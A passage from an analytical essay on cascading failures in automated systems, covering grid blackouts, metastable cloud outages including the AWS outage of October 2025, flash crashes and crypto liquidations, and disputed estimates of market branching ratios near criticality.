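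Nesti and colleagues therefore also examined how blackouts unfold by simulating a year of hourly conditions on a model of the German grid, removing one random line each time. At λ = 0.9, 90% of blackouts involved only one split of the network, and fewer than 4% involved four or more. A critical branching process would instead build large blackouts from many small steps. The simulated grid had fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the power law, so this test supports the mechanism but not the power law's exponent.

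The model also weakens premise 2 for power grids. If operators widened the margin by lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 and the network still split in the same ways, blackouts above any given large size would become only about 29% rarer under the model's formula. A wider margin may prevent some splits, but Nesti and colleagues expect only a modest benefit overall. They suggest investing in local generation and storage so that people can get through a blackout.

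*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) estimates that large blackouts pose more risk than medium ones in the western grid, but not everyone agrees that the largest blackouts matter most. With an exponent of 1.31, a blackout ten times larger is about 20 times rarer, so large blackouts would cut off fewer customers in total than medium ones. They would pose the greater risk only if harm grows faster than the number of customers cut off, as it might when hospitals and water pumps fail together.

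City sizes can explain why blackouts follow a power law, but they don't show how heavily loaded the grid is or whether its loading drifts. In the model of Nesti and colleagues, λ is fixed. Blackouts could follow a power law at almost any λ, so the power law alone is not evidence for premise 3. Similarly, if a few AI agents serve millions of people and most serve a handful, the number of people affected by each incident could follow a power law even if no failure spread from one agent to another.

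### Failures that outlast their cause

In cloud computing, automated programs react to failures within seconds, and their reactions can keep a failure going. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem overloads a system and a feedback loop sustains the overload after the problem has gone.

Retries are the most common loop. Suppose a service can process 100 requests per second and normally receives 60. Each client retries after one second without a response, making at most three attempts. The service receives no signal when a client abandons a request, so it keeps processing it.

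A short burst of traffic creates a queue longer than one second. Every attempt then times out, so each client makes all three attempts and the service receives 180 requests per second. The queue keeps growing after the burst ends. The service recovers only if new requests fall below about 33 per second, because three attempts for each request then total just under its capacity of 100. At loads below 33 it recovers from any burst, but between 33 and 100 it works well only until something disturbs it, and then it stays down.

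A retry is a clear example of local optimization, because it improves one client's chance of getting an answer but adds load for everyone else. The service also has two stable states and hysteresis, like Bouchaud's restaurant.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, explain why operators accept this danger. A database that can handle 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache (a fast store of recent answers) deals with 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Operators deliberately run in this vulnerable state because it is much more efficient, which is good evidence for premise 1. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, adds that avoiding this state is impossible for some systems and too wasteful for others.

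Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though some reports lacked the detail to confirm the classification. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors, including hidden software bugs, triggered about 45%, and surges in load triggered about 35%. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in the preceding decade were metastable. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, so these figures are a poor guide to how often small ones occur.

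The idea is older than its name. In a blog post welcoming Bronson and colleagues' paper, Brooker (2021) pointed out that people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such failures.

Metastable failure supports premise 2 but changes how premise 3 applies. A branching process becomes dangerous within a few hundredths of R = 1, whereas the service in the example is vulnerable at loads spanning two-thirds of its capacity. Competition for efficiency therefore doesn't need to bring the service to a precise point to make it vulnerable. How vulnerable it is still depends on load, since Huang and colleagues found that it takes larger and longer disturbances to bring down a lightly loaded system.

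Engineers can sometimes predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining queueing theory, simulation and emulation of services. A cloud operator could therefore measure how close a service is to becoming vulnerable more directly than most economists can in an economy.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

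On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region. The company's report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, gives enough detail to reconstruct it.

The trigger was an interaction between automated programs that maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program, the Planner, regularly issues new address plans, and three independent programs, the Enactors, apply them.

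1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans, including the one now in force. This deleted every address for the database in that region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

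Each program followed its own rules. AWS had three Enactors so the system would survive losing one, and this redundancy made the conflict possible. The table shows what happened next, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The addresses disappear, and programs can no longer connect to the database. |
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:24 a.m. | The manager of Amazon's physical servers cannot complete routine checks that need the database, so its leases on the servers gradually expire. |
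| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses. The manager begins renewing its leases but is soon overwhelmed. |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting some of the manager's machines. |
| 5:28 a.m. | All leases are back, but a backlog of network settings awaits processing. |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects that health checks are taking working equipment out of service. |
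| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic removal by the health checks. |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual machines at normal speed again. |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual machines normally. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main outage ends, although some database clusters need repairs until the next morning. |

Engineers removed the original cause after about two and a half hours, but disruption continued for nearly twelve more hours. The lease manager's collapse fits the definition of a metastable failure. It had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. The manager recovered only after engineers reduced its load.

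The health checks, meant to guard against individual failures, formed another feedback loop. They tested new machines before the delayed network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed the tests, left service and returned when they next passed. These constant changes overloaded the checking system, which caused more delays and led it to remove more capacity.

The outage is strong evidence that failures can spread between automated systems through dependence and overload, as premise 2 requires. It is much weaker evidence for a critical point, because neither R nor a distribution of outage sizes can be estimated from a single outage. AWS does not report how much spare capacity the lease manager had or whether that margin had shrunk over time. Many services also failed directly because they used the same database, which is closer to a common response than to a chain. The cascade also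 had limits, since virtual machines already running stayed healthy and customers could still use copies of their data in other regions.

The outage also reveals little about AI agents. AWS describes the Planner and the Enactors as automation that follows set procedures, and attributes the trigger to a flaw in those procedures. AI agents might notice that an empty address list makes no sense, but they might also retry failed tasks more persistently and in more varied ways than ordinary programs.

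AWS responded by switching off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to limit how much capacity health checks can remove and to throttle more tightly as queues grow. In the power-grid model, such upgrades are half of the cycle that keeps a system near its critical point. The other half would be a gradual loss of the added spare capacity as traffic grows or operators cut costs. Detecting that loss would require records of spare capacity from the months between outages.

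## Flash crashes in automated markets

In a market, buy orders are the buffer against a wave of selling. This buffer can vanish much faster than spare server capacity, because programs place most of the orders and can cancel them within milliseconds. The result can be a flash crash, a very large price fall that takes minutes or less and mostly reverses soon after. Exchanges time-stamp every order, so researchers can reconstruct a flash crash in more detail than a blackout.

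### The liquidity loop

An exchange keeps waiting orders in an order book, which lists how much traders offer to buy or sell at each price. Someone who wants to sell immediately trades first with the highest offer to buy, called the best bid, and then with the next highest. Market makers place many of these orders, both to buy and to sell, and try to hold little of the asset themselves.

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its price moves in steps of a quarter of a point. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that about 500 contracts typically waited at the best price in early May 2010. If the index is at 1,100 and 500 contracts wait at every step, an order to sell 1,000 contracts uses up two steps and lowers the best bid by half a point, or 0.05%. If only 50 contracts wait at each step, the same order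 uses up 20 steps and lowers it by 0.45%.

Volatile prices and thin order books reinforce each other. Market makers, whose narrow spreads leave little room for losses, offer to trade smaller quantities when prices swing more. Each incoming order then uses up more price levels and moves the price further, so market makers cut their quantities again.

A simple calculation shows how suddenly this loop can become unstable. Suppose market makers halve the quantity they offer whenever price swings double, which keeps their risk constant. If incoming orders cause a share g of the swings and news causes the rest, the swings are 1/(1 − g) times as large as news alone would make them. Under the market makers' rule, g is proportional to the amount of selling. If g is normally 0.4, doubling the selling raises it to 0.8 and triples the swings. At 2.5 times the normal amount of selling, g reaches 1 and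 the order book empties.

The calculation leaves out investors who buy because the price is low. They can end the loop, but they may need minutes to decide, while the market makers' programs need only milliseconds.

### 6 May 2010

The best-known flash crash hit American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the joint report on it by staff of the SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled traders all day, and by 2:30 p.m. offers to buy E-mini futures had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

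At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company that the press identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program's only rule was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

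| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose software trades very often and holds contracts briefly, are among the first buyers and accumulate about 3,300. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts. The E-mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls by another 1.7%, to 1,056. |
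| 2:45:28 p.m. | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software halts trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes. The price stabilizes and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 p.m. | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall. |

The 9% rule created a second loop. High-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. If each contract it sold led to k contracts of trading, the program would sell another 0.09 × k, so its selling would sustain itself if k exceeded about 11. The regulators' figures imply that about 55,000 contracts changed hands in the 15 seconds before the halt. Nine percent of that is about 5,000 contracts, more than all the high-frequency traders together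 held at any time that day.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. So the amount of selling alone can't explain the fall. The supply of buyers also mattered, and it began to recover during the halt.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had meanwhile bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, spreading the fall to the stock market, where a second crisis began at about 2:45 p.m. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after unusually large price moves so that staff could check for faulty data or news they had missed. Some firms then traded less, and many withdrew completely. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses left everyone else without buyers. Much of this withdrawal was a common response to the same price moves.

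Market makers had to keep quoting prices even when they didn't want to trade, so they posted absurd ones, and orders to sell at any price reached those quotes. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within about four minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier.

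### The part played by high-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that traded all day but held small positions, and classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

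High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the halt, investors reducing their holdings for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The regular intermediaries could absorb only a small part of that difference. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders took most of it.

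The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous days. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in price and found no significant difference between the crash and normal trading, although the slower market makers' behaviour did change. Even on normal days, high-frequency traders tended to trade just before the price moved. They accounted for 58% of the buying that used up the last contracts at a price before it rose, but only 34% of all immediate purchases.

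These results suggest that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but their normal behaviour may have made it worse. Selling 2,000 contracts to reduce risk is routine in a deep market, but on 6 May it coincided with a steep fall. As in the Amazon outage, the whole system could fail without any program breaking its own rules.

The study is not fully independent of the official account, because the regulators based part of their report on an early version of it and its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The study also cannot show how far the price would have fallen without high-frequency traders, because holdings and prices influence each other.

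### The dispute over the large sale

Some traders rejected the regulators' explanation. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the data company Nanex, calls the fund's sale a red herring. He blames one trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them within 50 milliseconds, using up ten levels of bids. Nanex also argued that the fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) had access to the fund's trading data for *The flash crash*, and an earlier version of their study found that half of the fund's orders were for immediate sale at the market price.

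The sale amounted to about 3% of an average day's E-mini trading. By a conventional estimate, it should have lowered the price by 0.03%, but the price fell by 5.12%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that such estimates ignore how much faster events follow one another in a busy market. By their calculation, a day in the market for index futures is equivalent to about 225 days in the market for a less heavily traded share. Their formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders in individual shares, predicts a fall of 0.61%.

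They suggest that speed explains the gap. The fund sold about 15 times faster than in comparable earlier sales, and in one of their models the temporary effect on the price is proportional to speed. Multiplying 0.61% by 15 gives about 9%, more than the actual fall. The sale could therefore account for anything from an eighth of the crash to all of it, depending on how much speed matters. The model also explains why the price rose while the program was still selling. In it, other traders take very fast selling as a sign of bad news, and the price recovers when none arrives.

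Menkveld and Yueshen instead attribute the size of the fall to a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in others by buying where the price is low and quickly reselling elsewhere. If they stop, the seller reaches only the buyers in one market. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the steepest falls. Their explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since arbitrage could have spread selling to the stock market at first and then failed when prices moved too fast. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

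The US government later also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues found such orders in the full order book, but they were far from the current price, where orders had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they support the regulators' explanation that a large, fast sale hit a market already under stress. They also found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed as the crash developed, but could not determine whether the delays frightened traders away or resulted from the rush of trading.

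### Thousands of smaller crashes

Much smaller and faster price jumps are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten successive changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, roughly a dozen per trading day, and rises were about as frequent as falls.

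The sizes of events longer than about one second fitted a power law well, but the fit was poor when shorter events were included. Johnson and colleagues place the change at about 650 milliseconds for price falls and 950 for rises. They infer that people influence the slower events and that machines alone produce the faster ones, because even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate.

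Johnson and colleagues' model resembles the minority game. Each agent chooses among strategies for buying or selling based on the last m price moves. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, or 16 when m = 3. Ten agents seldom share a strategy, so their orders largely cancel out. With 1,000 agents, an average of about 60 share each strategy, and whole groups buy or sell at once. In this crowded regime, typical price changes grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas in the uncrowded regime they grow roughly with the square root of that number. The researchers place fast machines in the crowded regime because programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple and can use little past information.

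This supports premise 4, since similar agents produce larger jumps, but the jumps come from a common response rather than a cascade. The researchers did not know who had traded, so they inferred the all-machine regime from how long events lasted. They acknowledge that other explanations may fit.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied every mini flash crash in the four most volatile months from 2006 to 2011 and attributed them largely to intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange executes immediately without checking for better prices elsewhere. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange. A single large sweep order could therefore use up one exchange's book and cause a crash without any reaction from other traders, even while good offers remained further down the books of other exchanges.

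Later data point to gaps in the order book as another explanation. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014, and 1,461 in a partly different set of 100 in 2021. The increase partly reflects 444 events in one airline's shares on a single day in 2021, when traders who had bet against certain companies were rushing to buy back shares. In both years, spreads widened before the jumps began, and the largest jumps tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues infer that many of the events may occur when traders cancel orders, leaving a gap that is then hit by a market order, which trades immediately at the best available price. They do not rule out other mechanisms.

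They also argue that the mix of people and machines is not responsible, since the pattern was similar in 2007 and 2008, when people did more of the trading. Like Johnson and colleagues, they had no data on traders' identities, so they inferred this indirectly. Many of the jumps did not reverse quickly. The price usually stayed near its new level for the first few trades, and it was generally clear within 50 to 100 trades whether the price would recover.

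Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, used data that distinguished high-frequency traders from others to study the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. They found that high-frequency traders usually supplied liquidity by trading against the move, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares made extreme moves at once. This fits the limited holdings that Kirilenko and colleagues observed, since a firm that can easily absorb selling in one share may reach its limit when it has to do so in many.

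### Whether the market was at a critical point

Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the 2010 crash can be seen as a form of self-organized criticality, in which any of millions of actions that day could have set off the cascade. Their own explanation, an exceptionally large and fast sale, fits this idea poorly. Such a sale could have caused the crash even if the market was not near a critical point, where an ordinary trade would have been enough. They also compare the day with 9 August 2011, when markets were similarly tense and the futures exchange handled a record number of messages, but no such crash occurred. This is only weak evidence against criticality, because most disturbances stay small even at a critical point.

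No one has shown that markets drift toward such a point either. Offers to buy E-minis shrank by more than half before the crash, but this happened within hours and in response to bad news. Premise 1 describes a slower process, in which agents cut buffers during calm periods to save money. Kirilenko and colleagues used records covering four days, too few to detect that process. Researchers would need to know whether order books became thinner, or traders' risk limits tighter, over months of calm.

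The ultrafast events offer little support for criticality. The shortest ones do not fit a power law, and the model by Johnson and colleagues does not predict one for them. Estimating how much trading is triggered by earlier trades is a more direct way to measure how close a market is to its critical point.

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs amplified a fall in prices. High-frequency trading made a fund's program sell faster, and the falling prices made other firms' programs stop buying. These programs followed fixed rules, so the crash is not direct evidence about AI agents that can change their strategies.

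### Forced sales in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges forcibly sold traders' holdings, whereas the fund in 2010 had chosen to sell. A trader with $1,000 who borrows another $9,000 can hold $10,000 of Bitcoin, but a 10% fall wipes out the $1,000, so the exchange sells before the price falls that far. Bitcoin fell by more than 14% that night, enough to wipe out any trader who held more than about seven times their own money in Bitcoin and had added no further collateral.

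The branching ratio R of such forced sales depends on how far each sale lowers the price and how much more selling each fall forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling $100 million lowers the price by 0.1%, and each 0.1% fall forces another $80 million of sales. R is then 0.8, and an initial sale of $100 million leads to $500 million of sales in total. If market makers withdraw a fifth of their orders, the same initial sale lowers the price by 0.125% and R rises to 1. The liquidity loop can therefore bring a market with heavy borrowing to its critical point even if nobody borrows more.

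CoinShares' total of $19 billion in forced sales can't be used to calculate the actual R, because it includes both sales caused directly by the tariff news and sales caused by earlier liquidations. Dividing the total by SKrypto's count of at least 1.6 million accounts gives an average of less than $12,000 per account, so the cascade involved many modest holdings, even if some were large.

Borrowing is a more plausible source of gradual drift than anything in the record of the 2010 flash crash. It can build up while prices are calm, and a crash then removes much of it, as a landslide flattens a pile that has passed its critical point. To test this for October 2025, researchers would need to know how much traders had borrowed in the preceding months and the prices at which exchanges would have sold those traders' holdings.

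### Why some losses last

Premise 5 requires cascades to do grave harm. Market prices can recover within minutes, but some investors may still be left with losses. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from earlier prices, so an investor whose shares sold at half their value had to accept the loss. If a cryptocurrency falls 9% and recovers an hour later, a trader who held it without borrowing loses nothing, but one who borrowed nine dollars for each dollar of their own loses almost all the money they put in if the exchange sold their coins after the fall.

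Kyle and Obizhaeva compare five crashes for which the size of the selling is known. Their formula predicts the fall in each crash but does not account for speed.

| Crash | Sales as share of an average day's trading | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Reversed within minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929, shares bought with loans | 265% | 46% | 25% | no |
| October 1987, funds that sold automatically as prices fell | 67% | 17% | 32% | no |
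| Three days later, one investor's futures | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% | yes |
| January 2008, a bank closing a rogue trader's positions | 28% | 11% | 9.4% | no |
| May 2010, the E-mini sale | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% | yes |

The two crashes that reversed within minutes involved by far the smallest sales, and in both the price fell several times further than predicted. A small sale made too quickly can exhaust the available buyers, but others arrive once they have had time to react. A sale as large as several days of trading needs buyers with far more money, who may demand a low price for much longer. Five cases are too few to establish a rule. But one of the two quick reversals happened in 1987, long before high-frequency trading, so flash crashes do not require machines that trade in milliseconds.

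A large fall in prices does not always damage the wider economy. Kyle and Obizhaeva contrast crashes caused by large sales, which are usually short-lived, with bank failures and government defaults, which take years to recover from. They attribute the recession of 2008 and 2009 to the collapse of a housing credit bubble, not to a bank's large sales in January 2008. Following Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, they blame the Great Depression on later monetary policy rather than on the 1929 crash.

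Debt can turn a fall in prices into lasting harm. When borrowers cannot repay, their lenders lose money and may have to lend less or sell assets, which spreads the damage to people who never traded in that market. A later recovery in prices doesn't revive a company that has gone bankrupt. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for cascades that reach banks and other lenders, and much less plausible for cascades that only move money between traders.

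Forced sales protect lenders, because the exchange sells while the collateral still covers the loan, but they also deepen the fall in prices. In 1929, lenders and brokers gave borrowers more time. New York banks took over loans that other lenders were withdrawing, some brokers halved the share of a purchase that customers had to fund themselves, and the sales stretched over five weeks. Kyle and Obizhaeva think this helps explain why prices fell by only about half as much as their formula predicts. Giving borrowers more time worked because the banks had money to lend and the central bank encouraged them to lend it. If the banks had been short of money, waiting would have exposed them to larger losses.

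## How much market activity is triggered by earlier activity

The branching ratio R of the forced sales in October 2025 is unknown, but researchers have estimated R for ordinary trading. They use statistics to try to separate events with outside causes from those triggered by earlier events, based only on when the events occur. Markets are the only shared system whose distance from a critical point researchers have measured repeatedly, although they still disagree about the result.

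### The Hawkes process

Most of these estimates rely on the Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, the events might be price changes. Their rate at any moment is the sum of a base rate, which represents outside causes such as news, and what remains of the boost from each earlier event.

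A curve called the kernel describes how a boost fades. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio R. (Studies of markets usually write it as n.)

As in any branching process with R below 1, each outside event leads to 1/(1 − R) events on average, including itself. If outside events occur at a base rate μ, the average rate of all events is μ/(1 − R). At R = 0.8, two outside events per minute lead to ten events per minute, or five for each outside one. Earlier events triggered four of those five, so R is also the share of all events that are triggered by earlier ones.

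To estimate R, researchers look for the base rate and kernel that make the recorded times most probable. This is difficult because a burst of price changes looks much the same whether it comes from a chain reaction or a rush of news. An analyst who assumes too steady a base rate will count some news-driven changes as chain reactions and overestimate R, while using a kernel that fades too quickly will lead to an underestimate.

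### An estimate that rose with automation

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied the model to E-mini futures, the contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Their data covered 24 million changes between January 1998 and August 2010 in the mid-price, which is the average of the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell. They used an exponential kernel, which has a single typical memory length, and fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes so they could treat the base rate as constant within each window.

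R was about 0.3 until mid-2000. It rose to 0.6 by autumn 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006, then stayed mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. One outside event thus accounted for about 1.4 price changes at the start of the period and three to five at the end. The estimate of R reached 0.95 at the peak of the flash crash.

To check whether busier trading explained the rise, Filimonov and Sornette scattered each day's price changes at random over the day and fitted the model again. The result ruled out that explanation, and they pointed instead to high-frequency trading, which accounted for less than 10% of share orders in the early 2000s and, by some estimates, more than 60% of American trading in 2009. But the two trends only coincide, and the data do not identify who traded. They also warned that their estimates were probably too low, because a short window misses activity triggered by events before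 it began.

### Longer memory and a constant ratio

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) studied mid-price changes in the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and reached a different conclusion. They fitted two-month periods with a power-law kernel, in which a boost fades quickly at first and then ever more slowly. They joined the regular trading hours of all the days in each period into one series and corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day.

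In these fits, R fluctuated around 1 for all 14 years, but the shortest reaction time fell at roughly the rate at which computers became faster.

Faster reactions can make R appear to rise when the window is short. With a power-law kernel of the kind they fitted, the share of triggering that occurs more than a time T after an event is (τ/T)^0.15, where τ is the shortest reaction time. About 32% of the triggering comes more than half an hour later if τ is one second, but only about 12% if τ is one millisecond. A half-hour window therefore captures more of the triggering in the faster market, even though R is 1 in both.

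Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They generated artificial events with R = 1 and ever shorter reaction times, then analysed them with an exponential kernel in half-hour windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the 2012 results.

### How a calm market can look critical

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied with their own simulations in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They generated events with a known R, introduced a flaw of the kind found in market data or in the fitting method, and then estimated R.

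| Flaw | True R | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the gaps between events are twice as long as the longest normal gap | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| The fitted power-law kernel has the wrong shape at short times | 0.8 | about 1 |
| The exchange sends events in one-second bundles, but the analyst treats their times as accurate to a millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |
| The base rate differs by 40% between two halves of the data | 0.5 | 0.9 |
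| Events are independent, but their rate varies from day to day as in the real market | 0 | about 1 |

The last result weakens the claim of constant criticality the most. In that simulation no event triggered any other, yet the fits indicated a market near its critical point for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012, and the usual test of fit could not detect the error. Activity in the real market often varied by a factor of two to five within two months.

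Correcting for the average daily pattern does not solve the problem. On 18 September 2007, a larger-than-expected cut in American interest rates set off a spike in activity at about 2 p.m. An analyst who subtracts only the average daily pattern would attribute much of that spike to chain reactions.

Filimonov and Sornette also found that a fitting program can stop at a poor solution. For March and April 2001, the best fit had an R of 0.08, while a much worse one had an R of 1.11, close to the value Hardiman and colleagues had reported. A more thorough search gave an R that was low until 2002, rose until 2006 and then fluctuated between about 0.8 and 1.1. These long-memory fits therefore do not rule out a critical market in the later years, although Filimonov and Sornette consider such fits unreliable.

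Each side had shown that the other could have obtained its estimates from a market where those estimates were wrong. The disagreement is hard to settle because slow reactions can only be detected over long periods, when the base rate is least likely to stay constant.

### Later estimates

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offered a simpler method that counts events in successive windows of equal length and does not require choosing a kernel. In a Hawkes process with long windows, the variance of these counts divided by their mean is 1/(1 − R)², or 25 at R = 0.8 and 10,000 at R = 0.99. The method reproduced the rising estimates of 2012. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), it also supported a stable R close to 1 over ten years. But a changing base rate also increases the variance, so the method does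 not remove the main source of error.

Other researchers let the base rate vary. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) used data from the first half of 2016 and found that models overestimated R unless the base rate could change within a few tens of minutes. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, likewise argued that ignoring trends, shocks and shifts makes memory look longer and stronger than it is. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which had to solve the same problem for chat messages, reports that fits to several months of market data reject criticality when the base rate can vary.

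The newest estimate comes from *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski 2026), a study of how trading systems should handle bursts of data. It covers Nasdaq-100 futures from January 2025 to February 2026 and counts each data packet from the exchange as an event. Almost all of these packets report a single transaction in the exchange's order-matching system. With an exponential kernel, the median R over 3,512 half-hour windows was 0.80. An event's boost fell to about a third within 167 microseconds, far too quickly for people to have reacted.

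That value is at the upper end of the range for E-mini futures after 2007, but it is based on packets rather than mid-price changes, so the similarity doesn't show that R has stayed the same. Maciejewski warns that the method may overstate R. Maciejewski also doesn't try to explain why orders arrive so close together.

The same study shows that the answer can depend strongly on the time scale. The variance of the packet counts divided by their mean was 52 in windows of a tenth of a second, 108 in one-second windows and 1,027 in one-minute windows. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula converts these ratios into R values of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.97. Maciejewski also shuffled the gaps between packets, which destroys any chain of triggering. The ratio was then about 17 for all window lengths, which the formula would convert into an R of 0.76. A high R from this formula therefore does not by itself establish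 that events trigger one another.

### Firms that reprice in response to one another

The estimate of about 0.9 for price changes among firms comes from a model by Makoto Nirei and José Scheinkman, which Bouchaud presents in simplified form. Scheinkman had earlier worked with Bak on the 1993 production model.

1. Inflation steadily erodes the real value of each firm's price.
2. A firm raises its price at a random moment, or immediately if the real value falls to a lower limit.
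3. The increase adds to the inflation that other firms face, by an amount proportional to a coupling J.
4. Firms already near the limit cross it and raise their prices too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 firms each raise their prices by 10% at a time and that their real prices are spread evenly over that range, so neighbouring real prices are 0.01% apart. If J is 0.9, one firm's increase adds 0.009% to the inflation the others face. On average, this pushes 0.9 firms over the limit, so R equals J.

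The researchers calibrated the model to data and found a J of about 0.88 to 0.95 for various countries. In the model, average inflation equals the inflation from outside causes, such as rising energy prices, divided by 1 − J. Repricing would therefore multiply outside inflation by about 8 at the lowest J and 20 at the highest. The model also correctly predicts that inflation fluctuates more when it is higher.

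This is evidence that strong coupling can arise without automated agents. But J is estimated by fitting a model, not by counting firms that raised prices because others had. If many firms reprice after the same rise in energy costs, a model that understates this common cause could overestimate the coupling. Bouchaud considers it an open question why J is so close to 1.

*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) used Hardiman and Bouchaud's method and found an R of about 0.99 for bankruptcies. The economic cycle could inflate this estimate, because a recession can ruin many firms at once without one bankruptcy triggering another. The paper tried three versions of the data to address this, and the result changed only slightly, but the estimate still depends on how well the analysis removed the cycle's effect.

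### Whether the ratio is near 1

The market estimates support a substantial R over short periods, probably around 0.7 to 0.8 in E-mini futures after 2007. They do not establish that R is within a few hundredths of 1, where very large cascades become likely. A moderate change in the base rate can shift an estimate by more than 0.2.

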